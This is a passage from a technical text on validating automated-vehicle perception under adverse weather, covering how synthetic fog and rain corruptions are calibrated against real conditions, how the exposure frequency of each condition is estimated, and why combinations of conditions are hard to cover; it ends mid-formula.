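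The image-editing library that Pettersen and Zhu used has a strength setting with no physical unit. On the fog scale of Li and colleagues, where full strength is an extinction coefficient of 0.06 per metre, a setting of 0.70 would mean a visibility of 71 metres. Pettersen and Zhu say that someone must calibrate the library's settings against real weather before the thresholds are useful in practice.

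Some of the results also seem to come from the library rather than the detectors. In snow, the confidence of all the detectors dropped sharply between 0 and 2.5% strength and then gradually recovered, so the lightest snow was among the hardest for them. A first-failure score is misleading here because the search stops at the first failure, even if the detector would succeed again at a higher setting. In the dark, the detectors worked until 90–95% strength, but the simulated night had no headlamps.

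The procedure also treats the detector's output on the clean image as the correct answer, and considers only the object the detector recognises best. A pedestrian the detector misses in the clean image therefore never counts as a failure. Li and colleagues avoid this by comparing detections with labelled vehicles and requiring a fixed level of performance across the whole set of images.

### Inferring intensity from recordings

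A fleet's recordings seldom include a measurement of the fog or rain, so engineers have to infer it. For fog, they can run the fog equation backwards. If a bridge has contrast C₀ against the sky on a clear day and contrast C in fog, and it is d metres away, the extinction coefficient is

β = ln(C₀/C) / d

If the bridge is 50 metres away and keeps 22% of its contrast, β is 0.03 per metre and the visibility (MOR) is about 100 metres. A 5% error in the measured contrast changes this estimate by only about 3 metres. In thin fog with an MOR of 1,000 metres, the bridge keeps 86% of its contrast, and the same 5% error gives an estimate from about 740 to 1,470 metres. A more distant landmark would give a better estimate in thin fog but would disappear in dense fog.

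The severity of rain is harder to measure because how the streaks look depends on both the rainfall and the camera's exposure. Engineers can instead train a neural network to estimate the weather. Halin and colleagues designed one that outputs a probability distribution over weather settings for each image.

Halin and colleagues average these distributions over many images to describe the weather a whole fleet encounters. In one test with 1,000 simulated images, the true values of fog density and rain formed three clusters. The average gave high probability to all three, but its overall shape differed significantly from the true distribution. The researchers attribute the difference to information that a camera image doesn't contain.

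They also tried to estimate the shares of three known kinds of weather in an unknown mixture. The method recovered the true shares of 20%, 30% and 50% almost exactly. However, the mixture reused the images that had defined the three kinds. Because the method averages, its output for the mixture had to be the same weighted average of its outputs for the three kinds, so new images would be a better test.

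### How errors distort the spread of intensities

Errors in individual estimates change the spread of those estimates, which determines how much driving seems to take place in extreme conditions. The errors therefore don't simply average out when we estimate how often heavy rain occurs.

Suppose rainfall during a fleet's wet hours follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 mm/h and a standard deviation of 3 mm/h. A camera-based estimate of that rainfall has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 mm/h. An engineer wants to know how often rainfall exceeds 16 mm/h.

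| What the engineer counts | Standard deviation (mm/h) | Share above 16 mm/h |
|---|---|---|
| True rainfall | 3.0 | 2.3% |
| Raw estimates, errors included | 3.6 | 4.8% |
| The most likely rainfall for each image | 2.5 | 0.8% |
| Average of distributions from a model trained on evenly spread weather | 4.1 | 7.3% |

The raw estimates spread too widely because the variance of the error adds to the variance of the true values (9 + 4 = 13). A model trained to give the single best answer spreads its estimates too narrowly. Because extreme rain is rare, it pulls unusual readings towards the mean, and the extremes nearly vanish. Averaging whole distributions is the worst of the three here, because each reading already contains the error once and the model spreads it out by the same amount again (9 + 4 + 4 = 17).

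Averaging works if the model was trained on weather in the same proportions as the fleet encounters. Halin and colleagues state a version of this requirement, but they trained on evenly spread weather. The fleet's proportions, however, are what the engineer is trying to find. The engineer can start with a guess, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. The engineer can also drive some cars with a calibrated rain sensor beside the camera, measure the variance of the error, and subtract it from the variance of the raw estimates.

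Records from a nearby weather station tend to understate severity, because stations often report averages. A cloudburst that drops 10 millimetres in ten minutes falls at 60 mm/h, but if the rest of the hour is dry, an hourly record shows 10 mm/h. Distance causes a similar problem. Fog can fill a valley while the station on the hill above has clear air, so the station's record includes neither the dense fog nor the sharp edge where a car enters it.

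Errors in measured intensity also make a detector's miss rate appear to rise less steeply with rainfall than it does. Some drives labelled "heavy rain" took place in moderate rain, which lowers the miss rate recorded for heavy rain, while heavy-rain drives labelled "moderate" raise the rate recorded for moderate rain. If the engineer sorts both the test drives and the fleet's ordinary driving by readings from the same kind of sensor, these errors can cancel out in the overall miss rate, but only if a given reading corresponds to the same mix of real rainfall in both. They don't cancel this way when the tests are simulated, because the simulator sets the rainfall exactly and only the fleet's readings contain errors.

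### Synthetic corruptions compared with real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared simulated and real conditions across many semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in good weather.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested each model twice. In the synthetic test, the model labelled Cityscapes images altered with the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C at severity level 3. They chose that level because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. In the real test, the model labelled images from ACDC, a dataset of similar streets in actual fog, rain and snow and at night. Both tests measured the average overlap between the predicted and true regions.

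They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. It is 1 if the models' real scores plotted against their synthetic scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in real scores that a linear fit on the synthetic scores accounts for.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Square of the correlation |
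|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

The result for snow is good, even though the synthetic snow doesn't look much like real snow. The result for fog is poor. Synthetic frost was a better guide to real fog than synthetic fog was, so a corruption's name is weak evidence of which real condition it represents. The low correlation between brightness and night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. There is no figure for rain, which is not among the 15 corruptions.

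Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. They also write that researchers no longer need to photograph bad weather, which goes too far. Part of the correlation may arise because some models are better than others in any weather. Measuring how much would require comparing models with equal scores on clean images.

Scores in simulated and real conditions can correlate perfectly even when the error rates differ, because adding a constant to all the scores in one condition, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose three models score 70, 60 and 50 in simulated fog and 45, 35 and 25 in real fog. The correlation is exactly 1 and the simulation ranks the models correctly, but every model scores 25 points lower in real fog.

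A correlation across models at one severity level does not show how a single model's performance declines as fog thickens, which is what a developer with one detector needs to know.

Comparing segmentation scores in synthetic and real rain is a better check. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) plots the spread of per-image scores in synthetic rain alongside those for real rain from ACDC and clear weather from Cityscapes. Scores on two existing sources of synthetic rain, Cityscapes-Rain and TPSeNCE, were generally closer to those for clear weather, so a model could do well on them and still perform poorly in real rain. ACDC and Cityscapes show different streets, however, so some of the difference in scores may come from the streets rather than the rain.

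*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, sets severity by matching the appearance of real photographs. It uses two image statistics that distinguish real rain from clear weather, and two for snow. It adjusts each synthetic severity level until its statistics fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those for real photographs. This keeps the levels from looking implausible, but by design it excludes the most extreme weather. The paper also acknowledges that matching appearance doesn't show whether a ranking of models carries over to real weather.

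### Equivalent rainfall

Xia and colleagues have the most complete method for checking artificial rain against real rain. They measure the artificial rain along the path between a sensor and its target, then estimate the real rainfall it represents.

Their test area was 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long, under three nozzles set to "drizzle". At each of 45 points, a laser instrument recorded the rainfall and sorted the drops into a table of 32 sizes by 32 speeds. They compared these measurements with over 10,000 one-minute samples of real rain, which the same type of instrument had recorded over a year in Zhengzhou, China.

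The method has four steps:

1. For each point, it finds real samples with nearly the same rainfall (within 10%, or 0.1 mm/h if that is more) and averages their tables of drop sizes and speeds.
2. It compares the artificial rain's table with this average. The result is a realism score, which is lower if the artificial rain contains combinations of size and speed that the real rain lacks.
3. It averages the rainfall along the path, giving more weight to the more realistic points. If Rᵢ is the rainfall at a point and wᵢ its realism score, the equivalent rainfall is Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ.
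4. It calculates an uncertainty from how much the rainfall varies along the path, then widens it if the drops are unrealistic or if a LiDAR responds differently than in real rain.

For the LiDAR check, they placed a dummy 20 metres from the sensor and recorded the number of points on it and their average brightness. They compared both with measurements of the same kind of dummy, taken with the same model of LiDAR, in a set of 728 recordings made in real rain.

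| Path | Plain average (mm/h) | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

Under the same "drizzle" setting, average rainfall varies by a factor of 2.5 across six paths that lie within 2.4 metres of one another, so a car that shifts slightly in its lane would be tested in different rainfall. In real rain, bigger drops fall faster, but in parts of this test area many drops were small and slow, possibly because the nozzles broke the water into a mist.

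Xia and colleagues recommend Paths IV and VI, which have the narrowest uncertainties and a LiDAR response close to that in real rain. Path V has the most realistic drops, but the LiDAR recorded too many points on the dummy there. A facility therefore has to check that both the drops and the sensor response are realistic.

The uncertainties in average rainfall are probably too small. On Path IV, rainfall varied from point to point with a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm/h. With nine measured points, the average would have a standard error of about 0.6 mm/h, but the method starts from 0.18 mm/h and widens it to 0.31 mm/h. It apparently counts interpolated values between the measured points as extra measurements. All of Path VI's values are interpolated from neighbouring paths.

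The term "equivalent rainfall" is also limited, because the LiDAR check can widen the uncertainty but never changes the rainfall figure. If the LiDAR on a path with an equivalent rainfall of 8 mm/h responded as it does in real rain of 12 mm/h, the method would still give 8 mm/h, with a wider margin. The real samples stop at 20 mm/h, so the method has no reference for a cloudburst. The check uses one LiDAR and a dummy at one distance, with no detector, so a LiDAR response that matches real rain doesn't guarantee that a detector would miss objects at the same rate.

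### What a simulator has to match

Estimating a detector's failure rate means multiplying its miss rate at each weather intensity by how often that intensity occurs. The miss rates can come from a simulator only if it expresses intensity in the same physical unit as the weather records, and if the detector misses about as many objects in simulation as on the road at each intensity.

Simulated and real error rates should match at each level of severity, not only on average. Suppose a detector misses 5% of vehicles in thin real fog and 40% in dense real fog, but 10% and 20% in the simulator.

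| Mix of vehicles met in fog | Miss rate in real fog | Miss rate in simulated fog |
|---|---|---|
| 80% in thin fog, 20% in dense fog | 12% | 12% |
| Half in thin fog, half in dense fog | 22.5% | 15% |

A developer who checked the simulator only against the first mix would think it perfectly accurate, and would then underestimate the misses in a foggier region by a third. The comparison has to be made separately for each band of intensity, and should also be made separately for near and far objects, because fog affects them differently.

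With miss rates near 10%, estimating the difference between simulated and real data to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,700 independent objects from each, in every band. A hundred frames of the same parked van count as little more than one object. Adding simulated fog to clear recordings of the same streets would reduce the number needed, because differences between streets would no longer add to the uncertainty.

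If a detector's miss rates in simulated and real fog don't match, the developer can sometimes adjust the visibility scale. For example, if simulated fog with a visibility of 80 metres produces as many misses as real fog at 100 metres, the 80-metre setting can represent 100 metres. But another detector may rely on different image features and need a different correction, so the developer needs to compare each new version with real fog again, at least in the visibility bands that contribute most to the failure rate.

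## How often each condition occurs

Engineers need to know how often vehicles encounter each condition, as well as the detector's miss rate in that condition. This frequency depends on the local weather, the position of the sun and the hours the fleet drives. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) makes the occurrence of each condition a separate claim in its template for safety cases.

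### Time, distance and episodes

Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 hours a year and its cars run into fog 50 times, for two hours each time. Fog then takes up 100 hours, or 1% of driving time, and a car enters fog 0.005 times per driving hour. The two figures are linked:

share of driving time = episodes per hour × average length of an episode in hours

Fog accounts for a smaller share of distance if the cars slow down in it. At 80 km/h in clear air and 50 km/h in fog, the fleet drives 0.6% of its kilometres in fog.

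The right measure depends on how the failure arises. If a detector misses pedestrians for as long as the fog lasts, the share of time spent in fog matters. If the software fails just as a car enters the fog, for example because its visibility monitor reacts too slowly, the number of episodes matters. A fleet that meets 6,000 one-minute patches of fog spends the same 100 hours in fog as one that meets 50 two-hour episodes, but enters it 120 times as often. Distance is the natural measure for comparison with crash rates per kilometre.

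*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) accepts exposure either as a rate or as a share of driving time. It also requires the probability of each detailed version of a scenario, given that the general scenario has occurred. For example, if there is fog for 1% of driving time and visibility is below 100 metres in a tenth of that fog, then fog that dense occurs for 0.1% of driving time.

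### Weighting the weather by the fleet's driving

Weather records describe all the hours in a year, but a fleet drives in only some places and at some times. To correct for this, engineers divide its driving into cells, one for each combination of place and hour, and calculate

occurrence = Σ w(g, h) × p(g, h)

Here w(g, h) is the share of the fleet's driving time spent in place g at hour h, p(g, h) is the probability of the condition there at that hour, and the sum covers every cell (g, h). The shares w add up to 1. Most fleets also need separate cells for each month or season.

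As an invented example, suppose a town has fog in 8% of dawn hours and 0.5% of other hours, and dawn makes up an eighth of the day. The share of all hours with fog is

1/8 × 8% + 7/8 × 0.5% = 1.4%

A delivery fleet that does 30% of its driving at dawn meets fog for

0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 2.8%

of its driving time. An engineer who took the first figure from a climate table would halve this fleet's exposure to fog.

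The calculation works only if the fleet drives as much in foggy hours as in clear hours within the same cell. If the delivery company cancels half its trips in fog, the share falls from 2.8% back to about 1.4%. Human drivers also make fewer trips in bad weather, so their recordings underrepresent it.

Robotaxi operators can decide centrally when and where their vehicles drive in bad weather. Waymo wrote in *What's in the forecast* (2022) that it was already using its knowledge of the weather to inform how it operated at a given time and place. How often a condition appears in such a fleet's logs depends on that policy, and would change if managers decided to keep the vehicles running in denser fog.

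Suspending service also reduces time in a condition much more than it reduces the number of episodes. Suppose a car would encounter dense fog 50 times a year, for three hours each time. If it parks after ten minutes each time, it spends about 8 hours a year in dense fog instead of 150, but it still enters dense fog 50 times.

### Where the local probabilities come from

| Source | What it provides | Main weakness for a road fleet |
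|---|---|---|
| Weather stations | Rainfall and often visibility, sometimes for decades | Each covers one point, which may be an airport |
| Weather radar | Rainfall over a whole region every few minutes | Averages over an area, can miss drizzle, doesn't measure visibility |
| Reanalysis | A continuous weather history on a grid, even where there are no stations | Grid squares many kilometres wide, too coarse for fog in a small valley |
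| Road sensors | Conditions beside the road | Road authorities often choose known trouble spots |
| Fleet logs | Conditions exactly where and when the cars drive | Only the weather the fleet drove in, with errors from its sensors |
| Expert estimates | A figure where nobody has measured | Hard to check, and memorable storms can inflate it |

(A reanalysis is a rerun of a weather model over past years, corrected with the observations from those years.)

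Weather stations and radar can miss conditions on the road. Waymo points out that weather can differ considerably between San Francisco's airport, which has a station, and the city's Sunset district. It therefore used its cars as moving weather stations and combined their readings into a fog map. The cars also detected drizzle that wet the road but did not show up on the National Weather Service's local radar.

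Rainfall estimates from cars also contain errors. *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021) reports a typical error of 2.42 mm/h after removing the 4.5% most uncertain estimates. An error this large matters little in a cloudburst, but it could make drizzle look like moderate rain.

Weather data can have gaps and errors even when it comes from a specialist site. The Met Office and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested vehicle sensors at Cardington in England from February 2022 to June 2024. *Machine Learning for Visibility Range Forecasting and Classification* (Devoto, 2026) reports that the longest gap in the weather data was 41 days. The raw readings also included an impossible air pressure of about minus nine billion hectopascals.

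If a gap like that falls in the foggiest part of autumn, the remaining data will make fog look rarer than it is. The period also contains February to June three times and the other months twice, so a plain average of all the readings would give those five months 52% of the weight instead of 42%. It is better to average the readings within each month first, then average the months.

Crash statistics are a poor substitute for weather records because the share of crashes related to weather also depends on how much bad weather raises the crash rate. *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather* (Neumeister and Pape, 2019) cites US government figures in which more than one crash in five is related to weather. If a fifth of crashes happened in bad weather, the share of driving done in bad weather would be 11% if such weather doubled the crash rate, but only 6% if it quadrupled the rate.

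The driving shares w can be as hard to get as weather data. The US file of automated-vehicle crashes does not record mileage, so *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) takes its exposure from totals that Waymo published, such as 170.7 million driverless miles in four metropolitan areas up to December 2025. Such a total is enough to calculate an overall crash rate, but calculating the rate in fog requires the miles driven in fog, or at least the miles driven in each place at each hour.

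Soiling and ageing need other records, because they depend on what each car has been through and when someone last cleaned or repaired it.

### Figures for heavy rain and fog

Some of the most useful rain statistics come from telecommunications, because rain weakens radio links as well as car radar. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes the rainfall rate, measured over one minute, that rain in a given place exceeds for a given share of an average year. *Proof of Concept Study* (Jones, Dudley and colleagues, 2020), a Met Office and NPL report on testing vehicle sensors, compares the ITU's values for London and Kuala Lumpur.

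| Share of an average year | Time per year | Rainfall exceeded in London (mm/h) | Rainfall exceeded in Kuala Lumpur (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 53 minutes | 26.5 | 99.2 |
| 0.1% | 8.8 hours | 9.0 | 34.6 |
| 0.15% | 13 hours | 7.2 | 27.8 |
| 0.3% | 26 hours | 4.7 | 18.3 |
| 0.35% | 31 hours | 4.2 | 16.5 |

The ITU calculated these minutes from monthly rainfall between 1951 and 2000 rather than measuring them with rain gauges. Its conversion factors came originally from 45 places in Canada, and the resulting estimates seem too low for the tropics. Jones and colleagues cite several studies of tropical sites that put the rain rate exceeded 0.01% of the time mostly between 85 and 145 mm/h, while the ITU's map gives about 90.

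Readers can use the table to judge a benchmark's levels. RoboDriveVLM sets its "hard" rain at 7.29 mm/h. Rain exceeds that rate for about 13 hours a year in London and more than 31 in Kuala Lumpur. A test at that level covers nearly all of London's driving hours but omits the heavier rain in which a detector is most likely to fail.

Occurrence is also sensitive to the exact threshold. Between 9 and 26.5 mm/h, the London values follow roughly

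share of time above R ∝ R^(−2.1)

If a detector's capability boundary is 10% lower than its developer thought, the share of time that conditions exceed it rises by about 25%. An error in the measured boundary can therefore affect this estimate as much as an error in the weather data.

Fog statistics are often less convenient because many climate tables count days with fog rather than hours. Met Office and NPL's *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024) reports overnight fog at Cardington on 20 October 2022. A table of foggy days would count that night the same as a ten-minute patch of fog at sunrise. It also wouldn't distinguish a visibility of 900 metres, which hardly affects a camera, from one of 50 metres. Engineers should ask for the hourly or one-minute visibility readings and count the time in each band themselves.

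### What an average hides

A rainfall rate in millimetres per hour means little without the area and length of time it was averaged over. The Met Office and NPL note that ISO 34503, the standard for describing operational design domains (ODDs), requires both to be stated. A rain gauge collects water over about a tenth of a square metre, while the archived radar data for Britain use grid squares of 2 by 2 kilometres.

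Jones and colleagues simulated the rain inside one such square. They took the radar record of a storm that hit London and south-east England on 23 June 2016, worked out how its rainfall varied across scales, and extended that pattern down to about a metre. Rainfall averaged 50 mm/h over the square, but a car crossing its wettest part would have driven through more than 150 mm/h.

If a car's radar tolerates a signal loss of 9 decibels over 200 metres, the car appears to be just within its limits in uniform rain of 50 mm/h, which causes a loss of 8.88 decibels. But in the wettest stretch of the simulated square, the loss was 13.9 decibels. To keep that stretch within 9 decibels, the car would have to treat an average of 27 mm/h as its limit.

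The average can also be too high for a particular stretch of road. Of the 16,384 paths of 250 metres in the square, about 40% lost more signal than the average implied and the rest lost less. A margin of 5 decibels covered 95% of the paths, and 3 decibels was enough when rainfall was measured in squares of 500 metres. The simulation reproduces a single violent storm, so the margins may be smaller in steady rain.

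Averaging over an area hides extreme rain, just as averaging over an hour does. Suppose a tenth of a grid square receives 110 mm/h for an hour and the rest receives 10 mm/h. The radar archive records the average, 20 mm/h, so it shows no rain above 50 mm/h even though a tenth of the area had it. If a developer measured a detector's miss rate against rain readings from a one-minute gauge beside the road, the weather records also have to give one-minute rates at a point, or be converted to them.

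A station's records can also miss a whole type of rain. The Met Office and NPL found that rain at Cardington never caused radar losses as high as some of those inferred from instruments elsewhere in Britain at the same rainfall rate. Their working explanation is that mountain rain contains more small drops, and Cardington has no mountains nearby.

### How often the sun is in the way

The sun's position can be calculated for any place and time, so estimating how often darkness and low sun occur takes less weather data than estimating how often fog does. Over a year, the sun is below the horizon for almost half of all hours everywhere on Earth, so the share of driving done in darkness depends almost entirely on the fleet's timetable.

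Li, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *A novel method for predicting and mapping the presence of sun glare*, calculated where and when drivers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would have the sun in their eyes. Their method takes a point every 40 metres along the streets and works as follows:

1. It calculates the sun's elevation above the horizon and its azimuth, or compass direction, for the chosen time.
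2. It takes the direction and slope of the road from the data attached to a Google Street View panorama.
3. It checks whether the sun is within 25 degrees of the driving direction horizontally, and within 25 degrees of the road's slope vertically.
4. If so, it finds the point in the panorama where the sun would be. A neural network has already labelled each pixel as sky, building, tree and so on. If the pixel is sky, the driver has glare, and otherwise something blocks the sun.

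At one site, the method predicted that an obstruction would hide the sun at 6:45 pm, and photographs showed the sun hidden at 6:46. The error was also under three minutes at seven other sites. Obstructions significantly reduced the number of streets with glare and how long the glare lasted.

The rule used by Li and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on how often glare occurs, though they did not calculate what share of the year has glare. The rule's horizontal condition covers 50 of 360 degrees, so a fleet that drives equally in all directions drives towards the sun 14% of the time. In Cambridge on 20 December, the sun stays below 25 degrees even at noon, so the limit is 14% for the whole day. In late June, the sun is that low for only about five of the 15 hours of daylight, so the limit falls to between 4% and 5% of daytime driving.

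Clouds and obstructions lower these figures. For example, if clouds hid the sun half the time and buildings or trees blocked it in 60% of the remaining cases (both percentages are invented), the December figure would drop from 14% to about 3%. The method does not include clouds, so engineers have to add them from weather records.

Real fleets don't drive equally in all directions, either. At 8 am on 20 March, the rule gives glare on roads heading between 77 and 127 degrees, which includes due east, and at 6 pm on roads heading between 236 and 286 degrees, which includes due west. Someone who commutes east in the morning and west in the evening can face the sun on both trips. For glare, the driving shares w therefore need a separate cell for each direction of travel.

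The winter figures are the least certain. Only 400 of the sites had panoramas from November to April, so Li and colleagues mapped obstructed glare only for the months when trees have leaves. Using those images for December would underestimate glare, because bare branches let more sunlight through. The 25-degree rule comes from studies of human drivers. Stray light may still affect a camera's image when the sun is just outside its view, so engineers should measure the angle for each camera.

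### Which conditions are reasonably foreseeable

Developers can't test every intensity of every condition, so they need a rule for when to stop. UN Regulation 157 requires that an automated lane-keeping system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable", but gives no number for "reasonably foreseeable".

de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, propose a threshold ε, in encounters per hour of driving. They look for a range of scenario values that a vehicle will leave only ε times per hour:

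N × (1 − P) = ε

N is the number of times per hour that the vehicle meets this kind of scenario, and P is the probability that the scenario's values fall within the range. Values inside the range count as reasonably foreseeable.

One test of this approach used 63 hours of driving, in which the car ahead slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times per hour. If at most ε = 0.1 of these events per hour may fall outside the range, the range has to cover 1 − 0.1/20.6, or 99.5%, of them. Two methods were used to estimate the limit on the other car's braking. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on every observation and adds the curves up. Extreme value theory fits a generalised Pareto distribution to only the hardest 10% of the braking events.

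| Threshold ε | Hardest foreseeable braking, kernel density | Hardest foreseeable braking, extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per hour | 3.01 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
| 0.01 per hour | 5.41 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |

Part of the difference is that the first method also sets a limit on the speed of the car ahead. But the lower row is an extrapolation. An event that happens 0.01 times per hour would occur an average of 0.63 times in 63 hours, so the data probably contain one example or none.

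The case study covers traffic rather than weather, but the formula can be applied to rain. Suppose a car meets 0.05 rain showers per driving hour, and a tenth of them peak above 20 mm/h. Suppose also that the peaks above 20 mm/h exceed it by 10 mm/h on average and follow an exponential curve, the simplest case of the generalised Pareto distribution. With ε = 0.001 per hour, the limit R satisfies

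0.05 × 0.1 × exp(−(R − 20)/10) = 0.001

which gives R = 36 mm/h. With ε = 0.0001, the limit rises to 59 mm/h. If extreme showers are more common than the exponential curve implies (a shape parameter of 0.3 instead of 0, with the same scale), the two limits become 41 and 94 mm/h. The stricter the threshold, the more the answer depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

The choice of ε is a policy decision that should account for fleet size. At 0.01 per hour, one private car driven for an hour a day leaves the foreseeable range about once every three months. A fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day leaves it 100 times a day, so it would be odd to call those events unforeseeable.

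Industry frameworks help decide which conditions the threshold should cover. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) describes Japan's SAKURA project, which divides the disturbances an automated car may face into traffic, perception and vehicle motion disturbances. Fog, glare and a dirty lens are perception disturbances. The Japanese car makers' association JAMA also classifies disturbance scenarios in its *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*.

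ISO 34502, the international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, applies only to limited-access highways, according to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*. Estimates of how often a condition occurs on such roads need to be reweighted before they are used for city streets.

A hazardous scenario usually needs another factor besides bad weather, such as a stopped car hidden in the fog. *Identification and Quantification of Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving* (Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues) therefore presents a method that identifies and quantifies whole scenarios, covering component faults as well as the functional insufficiencies addressed by ISO 21448.

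### When a condition never appears in the data

If a fleet has driven 1,000 hours without meeting dense fog, dense fog may still occur on its roads. Suppose that episodes occur independently at a rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is exp(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence:

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 hours, the upper bound is 0.003 episodes per hour, or one every 333 hours. (The 3 is the same number that converts an extinction coefficient into visibility, because both calculations ask when an exponential curve falls to 5%.)

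Fog comes in spells. If it is foggy at six in the morning, it will probably still be foggy at seven, so two consecutive clear hours provide little more information than one. People often ignore this when they apply the same rule to the share of time. They treat each hour as a separate trial, which would put the bound on the share of foggy hours at 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

Suppose the 1,000 hours come from one car that drove eight hours a day for 125 days, and that a foggy day typically has three hours of fog during the car's shift. If the days are independent and none of them had fog, the upper bound on the share of foggy days is 3/125, or 2.4%. With fog for three of the eight hours on those days, the upper bound on the share of driving time in fog is 0.9%, three times the bound from counting hours.

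A large fleet in one town makes the problem worse. A hundred cars can drive 1,000 hours in a day, but they all share that day's weather, so their data provide almost no evidence about how often the town has fog. Similarly, 125 days between April and August are poor evidence about November.

Clustering also widens the uncertainty when the condition does appear. In the invented town where fog fills 1.4% of all hours, a year contains about 123 foggy hours, which form only about 31 spells if the average spell lasts four hours. For a rare condition that starts and stops at random, as in the two-state model of a soiled lens, the relative standard error of the estimated share is about √(2/k), where k is the number of spells. With 31 spells this is 25%, so the estimate is 1.4% plus or minus 0.7 percentage points at two standard errors. Treating the 8,766 hours of the year as independent would give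 plus or minus 0.25 points.

Ten years of data reduce the margin of error to about 0.2 percentage points, if the climate is stable and one winter doesn't affect the next. Engineers can estimate the margin without assuming a particular model by resampling the record in whole weeks or whole winters, recalculating the condition's share of the time for each resample, and measuring how much it varies. Resampling single hours would break up spells of weather and make the estimate look more precise than it is.

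### Rare extremes and a changing climate

Building designers also need estimates of extreme rain. Jones and colleagues cite design guidelines for the London area in which a two-minute storm reaches 80 mm/h twice a year and 320 mm/h once in 500 years. Few places have 500 years of rainfall measurements, so the 500-year figure depends on extending a curve beyond the data, as in the shower example.

A storm that hits any one place once in 500 years may still matter for a large fleet. Five hundred years is about 4.4 million hours, so a fleet that drives 10 million hours a year, spread evenly over the day and the seasons, would meet such storms about twice a year on average. But cars in the same district share the same storm, so the operator might have no encounters for several years and then 20 in one afternoon. Treating those 20 encounters as independent in a safety estimate would greatly underestimate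 the chance of several crashes on the same day.

Old records may also describe a climate that no longer exists. The ITU's rainfall figures use data that end in 2000. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, which tends to make the heaviest rain heavier. If every rainfall rate in London rose by 7%, the share of time above a fixed limit between 9 and 26.5 mm/h would rise by about 15%, based on the power law in the ITU's figures. Changes in fog are harder to predict because they depend on local humidity, cooling at night and particles in the air. Using only recent years reduces the error from climate change but leaves fewer storms and fog spells to count, so it makes sense to calculate how often each condition occurs from both the long record and the recent one and compare the results.

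For a growing fleet, the driving shares w can change faster than the climate. The US crash file already lists Waymo crashes in newer markets such as Houston, Miami and Philadelphia. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* excludes them and keeps only the four areas with reliable mileage figures. If an operator moved a tenth of its driving from London to Kuala Lumpur, the share of its driving time with rain above 16.5 mm/h would roughly double, from 0.03% to 0.06%, even if neither city's weather changed.

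## Why combinations of conditions are hard to cover

Knowing how often fog, darkness and a dirty lens each occur does not show how often a car meets all three at once, or whether its detector works in those conditions. Testing every combination is rarely possible. Eight conditions at five levels each, counting absence as a level, give 5⁸ = 390,625 settings. At ten minutes per setting, a weather chamber would have to run day and night for more than seven years. A simulator is faster, but it has to apply each setting to many scenes. With only 1,000 scenes, the detector would have to process about 390 million images, and a ninth condition would multiply that number by five.

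Most of these settings rarely occur. Four-fifths of them combine six or more conditions, and only 4,065, about 1%, have three or fewer. But testers can't ignore all settings with more than three conditions, because some conditions lead to others. A wet winter evening can easily combine rain, darkness, spray, drops on the lens and glare from headlamps.

Real tools model more than eight conditions. The toolkit that Possenti and colleagues released contains 94 routines for altering sensor data: 41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar. Each routine has four severity levels, so there are 69,936 ways to combine just two routines.

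### How often conditions coincide

Suppose that heavy rain, dense spray and a wet lens are each present for 1% of driving time. If they were independent, all three would occur together for 0.01³, or one millionth, of driving time. But rain causes spray and wets lenses. If there is spray for 30% of the time in heavy rain, and a wet lens for 30% of the time when there are both rain and spray, the three coincide for

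0.01 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0009

or 0.09% of driving time, which is 900 times as often. A fleet that drives 10 million hours a year would spend 9,000 hours in this combination instead of 10.

Dependence between conditions can also make a combination rarer. Clouds usually hide the sun during heavy rain, so multiplying the separate frequencies of heavy rain and low sun would overestimate how often they coincide.

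The separate figures only set limits on the joint one. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of driving time with each condition, then

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2) ≤ share with all three ≤ min(p₁, p₂, p₃)

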